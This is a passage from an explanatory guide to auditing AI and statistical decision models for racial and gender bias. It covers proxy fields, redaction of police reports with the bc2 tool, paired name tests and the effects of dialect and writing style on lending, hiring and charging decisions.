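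Two of the input fields should also have been deleted. The Ghanaian data include the ratio of the amount granted to the amount requested, which nearly reveals the answer. In the American data, an analysis of which words influenced the models suggested that the loan's identification number did, although Azime and colleagues call that analysis inconclusive overall.

Because gender appeared in the profiles throughout, the study measures how sensitive the models were to format and cannot show what removing gender would do.

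### Choices to fix before the first run

An auditor who tries several prompts and then picks one can unintentionally pick the one with the smallest gap between groups. Writing down the settings in advance and reporting every result reduces this risk. The question in the prompt should match the label, so if the labels record lending decisions, the prompt should not ask about repayment. The audit should test several wordings and, if the data began as a table, at least two formats.

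The answer format needs the same care, because untuned Gemma 3 approved everyone when "A" stood for approval. Swapping the letters on half the runs would expose a preference for one of them. The auditor must also choose whether to record the answer or its probability. Azime and colleagues compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, which shows when a deletion has shifted the model's confidence without changing its decision. These probabilities are unavailable for some commercial models. Other models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the probability of the final word depends on reasoning that might vary between runs. With those models, the auditor can run each case repeatedly and record the share of favourable answers.

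Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At temperature zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring next word, though the output of models that run on a company's servers may still vary a little. The auditor can measure this variation by repeating an identical run. If 30 of 1,000 decisions change between two identical runs and 34 change when the auditor deletes race and gender, the deletion had little detectable effect. Without the repeated run, the auditor might have mistaken the 34 changes for evidence of an effect.

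A conventional model trained on similar cases shows how well the data can predict the outcome. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) reports one comparison on credit data in which a conventional model was right 81.3% of the time and a language model 62.8%. The gap between men and women in favourable predictions was almost the same for both, at 2.1 and 2.5 percentage points, so the less accurate model was no fairer by this measure. Both models must be tested on the same cases. About a fifth of the rows in OpenML's copy of the American loan file have a missing value, and dropping them for only one model would distort the comparison.

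An even simpler comparison is a rule that always gives the most common answer. Khan and colleagues' best model reached 96.5% accuracy on charges of medium severity, but answering "no" every time would have scored about the same, because 96.5% of the cases in their data had no such charge.

The model's training data may already include public datasets and their outcomes. The COMPAS file has been online since 2016 and the German data for far longer. Feng and colleagues put 700 of the 1,000 German records, with their outcomes, into a training set that they released publicly. One check is to give the model the first half of a row and ask for the rest. If it supplies the exact values, it has probably memorised the data. Recent or private records are safer, because a model that can't supply the values may still have been trained on them.

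### The included and excluded runs

With these choices made, the auditor can set up the comparison:

1. Give each case a random number, and store the person's race, gender and outcome under that number in a separate file. The model never sees this file or the number.
2. Write the included version of each case.
3. Copy it and delete only race and gender, leaving the order and wording of everything else alone, to make the excluded version.
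4. Put both versions to the same model with the same settings, starting a fresh conversation for each case.
5. Match the answers to the separate file, and compare the groups' results in each run.

The separate file must hold the true attributes, so the German credit data can't be used to audit gender. If the prompt includes solved cases, the run that excludes race and gender must leave them out of those cases too. Writing "race: unknown" is a different test from deleting the line, since the model may react to the word "unknown". Two further runs, one removing only race and the other removing only gender, would show which deletion had an effect.

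For the same comparison, the conventional model should also be trained once with the attributes and once without. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) did this with gender in a database of retail borrowers, using statistical tests that allow for chance differences. The tests detected unfairness when gender was an input. Without gender, most of the models passed, but some of the more complex ones still failed.

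## Removing the attributes and checking what still reveals them

Some of the credit models trained without gender still failed their fairness tests, perhaps because other columns revealed gender. To prepare the excluded run, the auditor therefore has to delete the "sex" column, find anything else in the file that contains the same information, and then measure how well someone could still guess race and gender from the rest.

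### Fields that state the attribute under another name

Titles such as Mr. and Ms. are the most obvious remaining clues to gender, followed by information about family. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) examines Adult, a popular census file on incomes, which has a column giving each person's relationship to the householder. Of the 19,716 people listed as husbands, 19,715 are men, and of the 2,331 wives, 2,328 are women. For husbands and wives, who make up 45% of the file, this column can therefore replace the deleted gender column. It reveals much less about the gender of others, such as those listed as not living in a family.

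European courts may treat a field like this as the protected attribute itself if the two are "inextricably linked." Using such a field against someone is direct discrimination, the EU counterpart of disparate treatment, and a lender generally cannot defend it by showing that the field predicts repayment. Weerts and colleagues think "husband" and "wife" would almost certainly qualify, but they are more doubtful about country of origin. All 23 people from Laos in the Adult dataset are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but 23 is a small number, and the EU's Court of Justice has refused to presume that everyone from one country shares an ethnic origin.

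Comment boxes need a separate search. If a loan officer writes "she returned from maternity leave in May", both "she" and "maternity leave" reveal the applicant's gender. A search for pronouns, titles and family words will find most such cases, but someone has to read the matches because a word can refer to another person and still suggest the applicant's gender, as "wife" does in a man's file. The auditor should search the finished prompts as well as the table, because the template may have added pronouns back.

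American lenders already do a version of this. Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026). Firms typically begin by checking the list of variables for protected attributes and for anything with no intuitive connection to creditworthiness. They then check which of the remaining variables correlate strongly with a protected attribute. Many sort the results into red (banned), yellow (needs more analysis) and green. Regulators have never said how strong a correlation is too strong, so the same variable could be yellow at one bank and red at another.

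### How bc2 redacts a police report

A police narrative is free text, so it has no columns to delete, and a simple word search does badly on it. "Will" may be a name or a verb, and "black" may describe a suspect or a car. Redaction software has to distinguish these uses and replace only the revealing words with neutral placeholders. Walia and colleagues published a detailed validation of bc2, their redaction software for California's prosecutors, in September 2026.

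The program first uses a Microsoft text-recognition service to turn the report, which may be a poor scan, into plain text. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then extracts the passages written in sentences, not the forms. In a second step, GPT-4.1 replaces names, mentions of race, certain physical details and locations with placeholders in square brackets. The software compares the result with the original and, if more than about 10% of the characters outside the brackets have changed, discards the output and tries again, in case the model has rewritten the story.

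Take an invented passage:

> Ofc. Reyes met Latoya Washington (B/F, 34) outside Eastside Market on Gratiot Ave. She said a W/M with blond hair had taken her black purse.

Following bc2's instructions, it would become something like this:

> [Officer 1] met [Victim 1] ([a Race 1 female], 34) outside [Store 1] on [Street 1]. She said a [Race 2 male] with [Hair Color 1] hair had taken her black purse.

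The word "black" stays in the description of the purse, and the victim is labeled [Victim 1] in every document on the case so the prosecutor can follow who did what. However, the labels Race 1 and Race 2 still reveal that the victim and the suspect are of different races.

The instructions leave almost all indications of gender in the text because California's law does not cover it. They suggest "[Man X]" or "[Woman X]" for a person with no stated role in the incident. An auditor who also wants to remove gender would have to write new instructions that replace pronouns and words such as "female", then check that readers can still tell who hit whom.

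bc2 goes beyond what the law requires by also hiding locations, including shops, landmarks and neighbourhoods, as well as hair colour, hairstyle and eye colour. It leaves the county in because the prosecutor works there and already knows it.

### What bc2 and its rivals miss

To test the program, Walia and colleagues filed 819 public records requests and collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states. For the coverage test, they kept 1,067 documents with at least 250 words of narrative. They excluded documents that showed signs that an agency had already blacked out names, because those redactions would have made the task easier. A document failed if the program missed even one item in its narrative.

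| Narratives containing at least one | Before redaction | bc2, first prompts | bc2, current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's name | 97.8% | 11.1% | 2.1% |
| Mention of race or ethnicity | 25.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Physical description | 23.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Location | 97.8% | 21.6% | 3.8% |

Overall, 3.3% of narratives kept an item that the law targets, and 6.7% kept any item that bc2 targets. The first column matters just as much for an audit, because only a quarter of the narratives mentioned race at all. If an auditor deleted only the explicit mentions, the versions with race included and excluded would be identical for the other three quarters, and comparing them would show no effect on those cases, however biased the model was.

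A stronger model, GPT-5.5, checked for leaks. People also reviewed 103 documents, and the team used their answers to correct for systematic error in the model's. The model's checks were strict and sometimes counted a person's height or the name of an interstate highway as a leak, though bc2 is not meant to hide either.

The first version of bc2 failed on 30.0% of documents. Its prompts did not reliably catch abbreviations that combine race and gender, such as W/F and B/M, and did not cover text in foreign languages, which can suggest ethnicity. The revised prompts list the abbreviations and tell the model to replace foreign text with an English translation, marked as translated. Readers can still tell from the mark that somebody spoke another language. The team found these problems in the same documents it then used to score the new version, so the new version's 6.7% failure rate may be somewhat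 too low.

Other tools missed names far more often than bc2. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, missed at least one name in 66.6% of narratives, Microsoft's Presidio in 71.3%, and OpenAI's GABRIEL, running on GPT-5.4, in 22.8%. These tools are meant to protect privacy and mostly do not target race, so it is only fair to compare them with bc2 on names. Even that comparison favors bc2, because its developers had tuned it on the test documents and nobody had tuned the others.

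How well redaction works also depends on the jurisdiction. The Harvard Computational Policy Lab's *blind charging* page describes the group's earlier tool, bc1, which was piloted in San Francisco and Yolo County, as hiding race "close to the theoretical limit". But bc1 relied on text patterns that the team had to adapt to each jurisdiction. Without that adaptation, it left a name in 95.5% of narratives in reports from 88 jurisdictions. A prosecutor's office that relied on the pilot results without adapting the tool could have been badly misled.

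California offices using bc2 reported incomplete redaction in 0.698% of the reports it processed in 2025. Prosecutors can report only what they notice, and offices seem to differ in how closely they look. Contra Costa gave missed racial information as the reason for abandoning 678 of 17,933 blind reviews (3.8%), while San Luis Obispo gave it for 2 of 10,737. Across the 15 offices that listed their reasons for abandoning reviews, the most common was that the prosecutor already knew about the case or had seen identifying information elsewhere, which accounted for 3,680 reviews. Another 751 failed because the redacted text was hard to read.

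### Whether a reader could still guess race

Even when every item on a redaction list is removed, it may still be possible to guess a person's race from the remaining text. Walia and colleagues measured this with the AUC, which is the chance that a predictor ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member. Suppose a predictor reads five reports and scores how likely each arrestee is to be non-White. The two non-White arrestees score 0.8 and 0.4, and the three White arrestees score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a non-White and a White arrestee, the predictor ranks five correctly and fails only on the pair 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect predictor would give 1. An AUC of 0.83 does not mean that 83% of yes-or-no guesses would be right, because accuracy also depends on the cutoff score and how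 common the group is.

The test used 1,445 reports with a single arrestee whose race was on record. About 55% of the arrestees were White and 36% Black. Grok-4.3, a language model from xAI, searched each report for many kinds of clue, including names, neighbourhoods, clothing, religion, vehicles, pets and ways of speaking. It scored each kind from 0 to 100 by how strongly the clues pointed to a non-White arrestee. To predict the arrestee's recorded race in each report, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the scores and recorded races from the other reports. They repeated this with fewer kinds of clue each time, and compared arrestees only with others from the same county.

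| Clues available to the predictor | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the unredacted report | 0.821 | 0.722–0.866 |
| What remains after the redactions the law requires | 0.702 | 0.659–0.726 |
| What remains after bc2's redactions | 0.627 | 0.579–0.664 |
| Only county demographics, alleged offence and basic features of the report | 0.529 | 0.501–0.587 |

The last row covers information that a prosecutor must have to decide the case. Its AUC of 0.529 is the baseline for the study's headline figure, that bc2 removes 43.1% of the signal left after the legally required redactions. The extra redactions lower the AUC from 0.702 to 0.627, a drop of 0.075, which is about 43% of the 0.173 drop needed to reach the baseline. If the baseline were pure guessing, at 0.5, the share would be 37%. The study's choice is reasonable because no redaction could hide the county or the offence.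 Even so, about a third of the avoidable signal in the original reports remains after bc2's redactions, and all of these shares are rough because the intervals are wide.

Individual cases also differ widely from the average. In 532 of the unredacted reports, the predictor classified the arrestee as White or not White with at least 90% confidence. After bc2's redactions, it still did so for 172 of those reports.

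These figures assume that redaction works perfectly. For the second and third rows, the researchers dropped whole kinds of clue from the calculation instead of having grok-4.3 score the text bc2 produced, so a name that bc2 missed would not count. But the figures could overstate how revealing the surviving clues are. The scores for clothing or vehicles seem to come from the full report, and if grok-4.3 had already seen the arrestee's name there, the name could have influenced those scores.

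As a check that did not rely on grok-4.3, the team converted each unredacted narrative into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a predictor on those numbers and the baseline information. It reached an AUC of 0.673, well below the 0.821 from grok-4.3's scores on the same reports. The team thinks 1,445 reports were too few for this method. A low score from such a predictor on redacted text would therefore be weak evidence that the redaction had worked.

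Nobody knows yet whether experienced prosecutors would guess better or worse than these predictors. When a language model predicts charges, the relevant reader is the model itself, so the auditor can give it the redacted file, ask it to estimate the person's race and compute the AUC of its answers. Weerts and colleagues recommend testing for proxies with the same kind of model that will make the decisions, so that the test can pick up whatever patterns the deployed model could. Walia and colleagues chose grok-4.3 because most other models they tried tended not to give strong probabilities for any race, possibly because of how their developers had trained them. That tendency affects what a model writes about race but may not affect what it infers when it recommends a charge, so a model that declines to answer has not passed.

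### Testing one field at a time

AUC can also miss this kind of problem because it summarises a whole population, so it can stay near 0.5 even when a field fully reveals the group membership of a few people. Sharma created 10,000 artificial records in which 20% of people belonged to a group and 1% had a rare value in one field. Even when over 90% of those with the rare value were group members, the field's AUC was only 0.51. A model could still learn to treat those 100 or so people differently.

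Sharma's alternative, published in November 2026, looks for the most revealing part of each field. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending marketplace that funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods. The test flags a field X as a proxy for a group if, for some value or range of values,

P(Z=1 | X) ≥ T

where Z=1 means that the person belongs to the group. The left side is the share of people with that value who are members. For a category such as occupation, the auditor calculates the share for each job. For a number such as income, the auditor can sort people into ten equal bands and calculate it for each band. Very small bands will produce high shares by chance, so Sharma compares T with a cautious lower estimate of the share.

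The threshold depends on how common the group is:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of everyone in the data, and B is the highest Bayes factor the auditor will tolerate. The Bayes factor is how many times more common a value is among members of the group than among non-members. If B is 19, T is 9.5/(0.5 + 9.5), or 0.95, for a group that makes up half the population, and 0.57/(0.97 + 0.57), or about 0.37, for a group that makes up 3%. A field can therefore be a proxy for the smaller group even if most people with the revealing value do not belong to it, because 37% is far above the group's 3% share. If the threshold were 95% for every group, the Bayes factor would have to reach 614 for the 3% group but only 4.75 for a group that makes up 80%.

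On the Adult data, with B at 19, the test flagged "husband" for men and "wife" for women. It also flagged work as a servant in a private household for women, who were 94% of the 242 people in that job, and birth in Jamaica or Haiti for Black people. It flagged nothing for White people. They make up 85.5% of the file, which puts T at 99.1%, so the test would flag a value only if almost everyone who had it was White. This is a weakness, because a lender can discriminate by favouring the majority as well as by marking down a minority.

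Sharma uses 19 only as an illustration and leaves the choice to the lender, who could pick a number high enough that any field it wants to keep would pass. One suggestion is to calculate B for fields that regulators and lenders already accept, such as credit scores, and use the results as reference points. That would make the test consistent with current practice, but an auditor who doubts current practice would learn little from it.

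Estimated group labels make the test miss real proxies. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* explains that most lenders outside the mortgage business have to estimate race. Suppose the estimates average 0.9 for true members of a group and 0.1 for everyone else, and true members make up 95% of the people in some income band. The estimated share will be only 86%, so a test with a 95% threshold will miss the band. Sharma proposes lowering the threshold to match. No adjustment can fix a test of ZIP codes against labels estimated from addresses, because those labels are themselves based on location.

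### Weak clues that add up

Each field can pass this test while the file as a whole fails. Suppose that 20% of a lender's applicants belong to a group, that living in a certain city is 4 times as common among members as among others, and that a certain job is 5 times as common. Before anyone looks at the file, the odds that an applicant is a member are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Each clue multiplies the odds by its Bayes factor:

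| What the reader knows | Odds of membership | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 20% |
| City | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 50% |
| Job | 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 | 56% |
| City and job | 0.25 × 4 × 5 = 5 | 83% |

When B is 19, the threshold for this group is 82.6%. The city and the job are each well below it alone, but just above it together. Latoya Washington's file would still contain a city, a job and a university after the auditor removed her name.

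Multiplying in this way is correct only if the clues are independent within each group, so that members who live in the city are no more likely than other members to have the job, and the same is true of non-members. A city and a postcode inside it overlap, for example, so the postcode adds less evidence once the city is known than its own Bayes factor suggests. Lenders also assume independence when they estimate race with the standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which multiplies evidence from a surname by evidence from an address. Coots and colleagues used this method for the loans they studied. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) notes that the assumption introduces a bias, which Greengard and Gelman have analysed.

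Some combinations of facts reveal more than multiplying the evidence from each would predict. Weerts and colleagues describe a boys' school that later admitted girls. If the school has 1,000 graduates over 40, all of them men, and 1,000 younger graduates, half of them women, then an applicant who went there is 75% likely to be a man. Being over 40 reveals almost nothing about gender by itself, but an applicant who is over 40 and went to the school is certain to be a man.

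Testing every combination of fields is not practical. Twenty fields form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and with so many tests, some combinations will seem to reveal the attribute by chance. It is better to train one predictor of the attribute on all the remaining fields and test it on cases left out of training.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness setting* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) tests whether conventional models can still predict gender after sensitive attributes are removed. On the Adult data, without the columns for gender and marital status, the models predicted gender with an AUC of 0.94. The researchers then also removed age, race and every field that had a correlation above 0.35 with any of these four attributes. That left six fields covering education, occupation, type of employer, capital gains, capital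 losses and weekly hours. The AUC fell only to about 0.80. None of the six fields was strongly correlated with gender, so a lender checking them one at a time could have approved them all.

Sharma acknowledges that fields that each fall below T can still reveal a group together, and expects lenders to deal with this through disparate impact testing. But one bank employee interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". Others described examinations by regulators as a stronger motive than private lawsuits. Federal regulators have since dropped disparate impact in lending, so some lenders may now do little beyond checking one field at a time.

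### What is lost by removing more

If the remaining fields still reveal a person's race or gender, the auditor could keep deleting fields until they no longer do, but many of the revealing fields are also useful. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes Barocas and Selbst's warning that withholding such data often removes information with a justifiable bearing on the decision.

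When Cornacchia and colleagues cut the Adult data to six fields, the accuracy of their best income predictor fell from 87.0% to 83.8%, and that of a logistic regression fell from 81.0% to 73.7%. Fairness did not reliably improve. The equal opportunity gap between men and women narrowed from 6.4 to 4.0 percentage points for the best predictor but widened from 2.2 to 7.0 for another. A lender using a less accurate model turns down more people who would have repaid, and they may belong to the group that the deletion was meant to protect.

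Removing a single field can reduce predictive performance much less. In Californian census data from 2018, Sharma's test flagged education at a lower setting of B = 3, because people without a high-school diploma were unusually likely to be recorded as "some other race". Dropping education reduced the AUC of an income predictor from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma proposes adjusting such a field instead of deleting it.

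Removing race from police reports may also remove evidence. If the case against a suspect depends on whether he matches the victim's description, a prosecutor who reads "[Race 2 male] with [Hair Color 1] hair" cannot judge the match. Placeholders such as [Store 1] limit the loss by preserving the type of place. Walia and colleagues also argue for leaving quotations in their original words, even when a victim speaks a dialect such as African American Vernacular English, because paraphrasing would alter the facts the prosecutor has to weigh.

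A field that reveals race or gender does no harm in a decision if the model ignores it. For conventional models, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes trying to predict the group from how much each field contributed to each decision, rather than from the fields themselves. A field that reveals race but never affects the decision then does not help predict the group. An auditor who finds that a language model can infer race should likewise check whether its answers depend on race before deleting information that an accurate decision needs.

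## Testing whether the model acts on names, places and ways of speaking

Predictability scores show only that a file contains clues to race or gender. To find out whether the model acts on a clue, an auditor can run a paired test, changing only that clue and checking whether the model's answer changes. Social scientists have run such tests on people for at least fifty years, typically by sending employers matching applications under different names.

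### How to run a paired test

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, adapted the design to language models. They started from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and the transcript of a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, and had eight models from 2023 and 2024 rate them from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. Those models are out of date, but the procedure still works:

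1. Choose a signal and collect several examples of it. Gaebler and colleagues used 20 full names for each group, so no result hung on the associations of a single name.
2. Remove anything that contradicts the signal.
3. Keep everything else the same, as in the included and excluded runs.
4. Decide at random which names go with which file.
5. In a separate run, ask the model for the applicant's race and gender, to check that the signal registers. In the hiring study the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases.
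6. Compare the two answers within each pair.

If the auditor renamed Latoya Washington "Claire Olson", her file would still describe a Howard graduate from Detroit, and the model might react to the unusual combination rather than to the new name. Gaebler and colleagues replaced every applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities and took out words such as "husband" and "mother".

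Comparing decisions within pairs removes the effect of differences between applicants. Income and credit history, which explain most of the variation in loan decisions, are the same within each pair.

Suppose an auditor tests a model on 200 loan files, each under a typically Black name and a typically White name. The model gives both versions the same answer for 184 files. It approves only the version with the White name for 12 files, and only the version with the Black name for 4. The net gap is (12 − 4)/200, or 4 percentage points in favor of White names.

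The exact form of McNemar's test uses the 16 pairs that disagree to assess whether this could be chance. If the names made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of 12 or more heads in 16 tosses is 2,517/65,536, or 3.8%. Doubling it to include equally lopsided splits in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.08.

The difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But the audit doesn't rule out a real gap of 4 points, which would matter to applicants, because 200 pairs are too few to detect one reliably. With 400 pairs and the same proportions, 24 against 8, the p-value would be about 0.007. Among 1,500 mortgage pairs, Tripathy and Buckmann found 12 disagreements in one direction and 10 in the other. The p-value there is 0.83, and the larger sample is much better evidence that the names made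 little difference on average.

Some of the 16 disagreements may be noise, which the auditor can estimate by repeating an identical run. Noise goes in both directions, so it tends to hide a gap rather than create one. A more serious mistake is to treat related pairs as independent. Twenty files with ten pairs of names each also make 200 pairs, but one unusual file could account for ten of the disagreements. Gaebler and colleagues therefore grouped their results by original application when they calculated the uncertainty.

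Passing a test on names gives limited assurance, because a system that removes names before the model reads the file will pass even if the model acts on other signs of race or gender. In the hiring study, removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs hardly changed the relative rates at which one of the models favoured each group's real applicants, and a predictor could still recover much of the applicants' race and gender. The auditor has to test the signals that remain in the file the model receives.

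### Different signals give different answers

Auditors often use names to signal race and assume that any other signal would give the same result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. In January 2026, they ran 14.8 million prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. Users in the prompts asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to request, or whether some treatment was illegal. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender.

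The researchers signalled race in four ways: a first name, a rewrite in African American Vernacular English, a record of earlier conversations with a real user from the group, or a plain statement such as "User is a Black male". For each question, they measured how far the signal shifted the model's answer compared with no signal. They then checked whether two signals of the same group shifted the answers to the same questions in the same direction.

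The type of signal in the prompt mattered more than the identity it conveyed. The effects of Black and White versions of the same signal had a correlation of about 0.98. The correlation was 0.84 between names and plain statements of identity, and only about 0.49 between dialect and the other signals. Names from three different lists had nearly identical effects, with a correlation of 0.99.

Conclusions about bias can therefore change with the signal an audit uses. In eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models, two signals showed gaps between Black and White users in opposite directions, and the two estimates differed by more than chance would explain. The same was true for gender in eight of the nine. Tonneau and colleagues then used the direction most signals agreed on as a reference. An audit with only one signal would have contradicted it 32.4% of the time for race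 and 22.6% for gender. The signals that agree could all be misleading, so the majority direction is not necessarily correct.

Part of the explanation is that some signals barely register. The researchers asked the models to infer the race of users whose prompts carried a signal that they were Black, with "unknown" as a permitted answer:

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B answered "Black" | GPT-5.2 answered "Black" |
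|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversations | under 2% | under 2% |

Signals also change other features of the text, such as how easy it is to read. By a standard measure based on sentence and word length, the dialect versions were easier to read and the versions with earlier conversations were harder. Readability predicted the answers in all nine combinations, even after the researchers controlled for race.

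These were requests for advice, so the figures do not apply directly to loans or charges. But *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* found the same kind of reversal in judgments about hiring. All 19 models, tested in early 2026, called people with Black names hireable slightly more often than people with White names, by 3.1 percentage points on average. When the same self-introduction was written in African American Vernacular English instead of standard English, all 19 called its writer hireable less often, by 30.5 points on average. An auditor who tested only names would have concluded that the models favour Black applicants.

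The study's explanation is that developers overcorrected when they trained models against the best-known form of the test, in which a Black name lowers an applicant's chances. That is plausible, because the same Black names still lowered ratings of self-discipline by 6 points. However, the dialect figure is based on only 15 pairs of introductions, and some of the gap may be due to informal wording in a setting where people expect formality.

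Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing with several signals that occur in real use, checking what else each one conveys, and reporting the results for each separately. On a loan form, the signals might be the name, city, university and employer. In a redacted police report, they would include quoted speech.

### Separating race from class

Names convey social class as well as race, as researchers who test human employers have long recognised. If a model treats Latoya worse than Claire, the difference may come from the family income that the names suggest. An auditor can reduce this problem by first asking people to estimate education or income from each name alone, then keeping Black and White names with similar estimates. It also helps to include White names that suggest a poorer background. If the model treats those like the Black names, class is the likelier explanation. Stating the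 applicant's income, job and education leaves less for the model to infer from the name, though it might still use the name.

Cities need the same care. Moving an applicant from Detroit to a rich, mostly White suburb changes local incomes and house prices along with the racial make-up of the neighbours. A better design uses four kinds of place and puts the same applicants in each. These approval rates are invented:

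| | Mostly Black city | Mostly White city |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-income | 50% | 54% |
| Higher-income | 58% | 62% |

An auditor who compared only the lower-income Black city with the higher-income White one would report a gap of 12 points. The full table shows that 8 of those points are associated with local income and 4 with racial make-up. Each cell should contain several cities, because any two cities differ in many ways besides income and racial make-up.

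Even if class explains a gap, the lender would need a justification for it wherever disparate impact law applies.

### Dialect and hypothetical convictions

Redaction usually leaves dialect in quoted speech, where it can affect a model that reads the report. The best-known evidence comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which adapted the matched guise method. In that method, linguists play recordings of different languages or dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. The language models instead read short texts in African American English or standard English, many of them tweets paired with a translation that kept the meaning.

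In one experiment, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant accused of an unspecified crime, with one such text as the only evidence. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In another, the models had to sentence a defendant who had committed murder to life in prison or death. They chose death for 27.7% of the speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the speakers of standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain the models' negative stereotypes about speakers of African American English.

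The newest of the 12 models was GPT-4, so the percentages don't describe current models. The trials were also unlike any real case, because the models had to give a verdict without relevant evidence. Dialect may matter much less when a file contains such evidence.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans later ran a similar trial on four small open models from 2024 and got quite different results, reported in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026). Three of the models convicted speakers of African American English slightly less often than speakers of standard English, by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points. The fourth, Saul-7B, which was trained on legal documents, convicted them 2.9 points more often. When the prompt instead stated that the speaker was Black or white, all four models convicted the Black speaker less often, by 6 to 15 points. For these models, deleting the racial label would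 have removed a large advantage for Black defendants and left the dialect, which had a much smaller effect.

Dialects also differ in prestige, and an experiment that compares only two dialects cannot separate the effect of prestige from that of race. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, added Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, which share a nationality but differ in prestige. The researchers gave ten open models 260 sentences in four versions and measured how strongly each version led the models to expect words such as "reliable" or "risky". All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English had more favorable associations than standard American English when the speaker was a prospective tenant, and less favorable ones when the relationship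 was closer, as with a roommate. Prestige therefore seems to matter separately from identity. The experiment measured word associations, not housing decisions. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, and two native speakers checked them.

### Writing style and the luck of the wording

A person's writing can suggest age, schooling or class even when it isn't in dialect. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested whether language models act on such cues, using American consumers' complaints about financial companies. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, such as that of a young, rural, low-income writer with a high-school education, and were told to keep every fact. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option, then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment. The study did not vary race or gender, but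 its method suits an audit of either.

Complaints written in the styles of older, college-educated and higher-status people received slightly better remedies. On 1,000 complaints that Priest had held back for the final test, the largest gap between groups in the rate of payments was 0.47 percentage points, between college and high-school styles with GPT-4o-mini. Since that model awarded money only 8.6% of the time, complaints in high-school styles were about 5% less likely to get it.

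Individual complainants faced a larger risk. GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3% of the time. With Jev, the figure was 2.6% or 3.3%, depending on which model rewrote the complaints. Most of these changes cancelled out across groups, so an audit that measured only average gaps would have missed them.

Most of the instability came from wording in general, with little from the kind of person the wording suggested. Priest measured how much of Jev's probability moved from one remedy to another, where 0 means none and 1 means all of it:

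| What changed | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same text again) | 0.021 |
| The order of the options | 0.058 |
| The wording, with the same intended style | 0.091 |
| The wording and the intended style | 0.092 |

Rewording text and changing its intended style had almost no more effect than rewording alone. A dialect test also needs to control for rewording, because translating a statement into another dialect changes its wording. The auditor can write two versions of the statement in each dialect and check whether answers differ more between dialects than within one.

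Rewriting a complaint can also change its facts. When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 compared a sample of rewrites with the originals, Claude flagged 3.3% for a change that might affect the remedy and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%. Most of the instability remained after excluding the flagged texts. Priest also deliberately changed some facts, for example by adding a documented bank error. The gap in decisions between stronger and weaker cases was at least 49 times the largest gap between styles. Without this check, the style gaps might have been small only because the models were ignoring the complaints.

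### Why asking the model is not enough

Asking a model directly what it infers about a writer may produce a guess even when the text gives no evidence for one. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, told 18 models to infer the race, gender and other characteristics of people who had asked neutral questions that revealed none of these, such as how to improve a credit score. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. When models guessed a race, they nearly always guessed White.

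These guesses are weak evidence about how the models make decisions. The prompt asked for them, and another prompt that encouraged the models to abstain eliminated almost all guesses about race and gender. Panda and colleagues also tested whether guesses about gender affected later answers in three of the models. Each model's ordinary answer was slightly closer to the answer it gave when told the gender it had guessed than to the answer it gave when told the other gender. However, the test did not involve decisions about people.

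A model's stated guess about a user also may not reveal how the user's way of writing affects its answers. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, OLMo 2 never labelled a user Black on the basis of dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. GPT-4o-mini labelled 96% of Priest's rewrites "young" and 92% "college" regardless of the intended style, but its decisions still varied with style.

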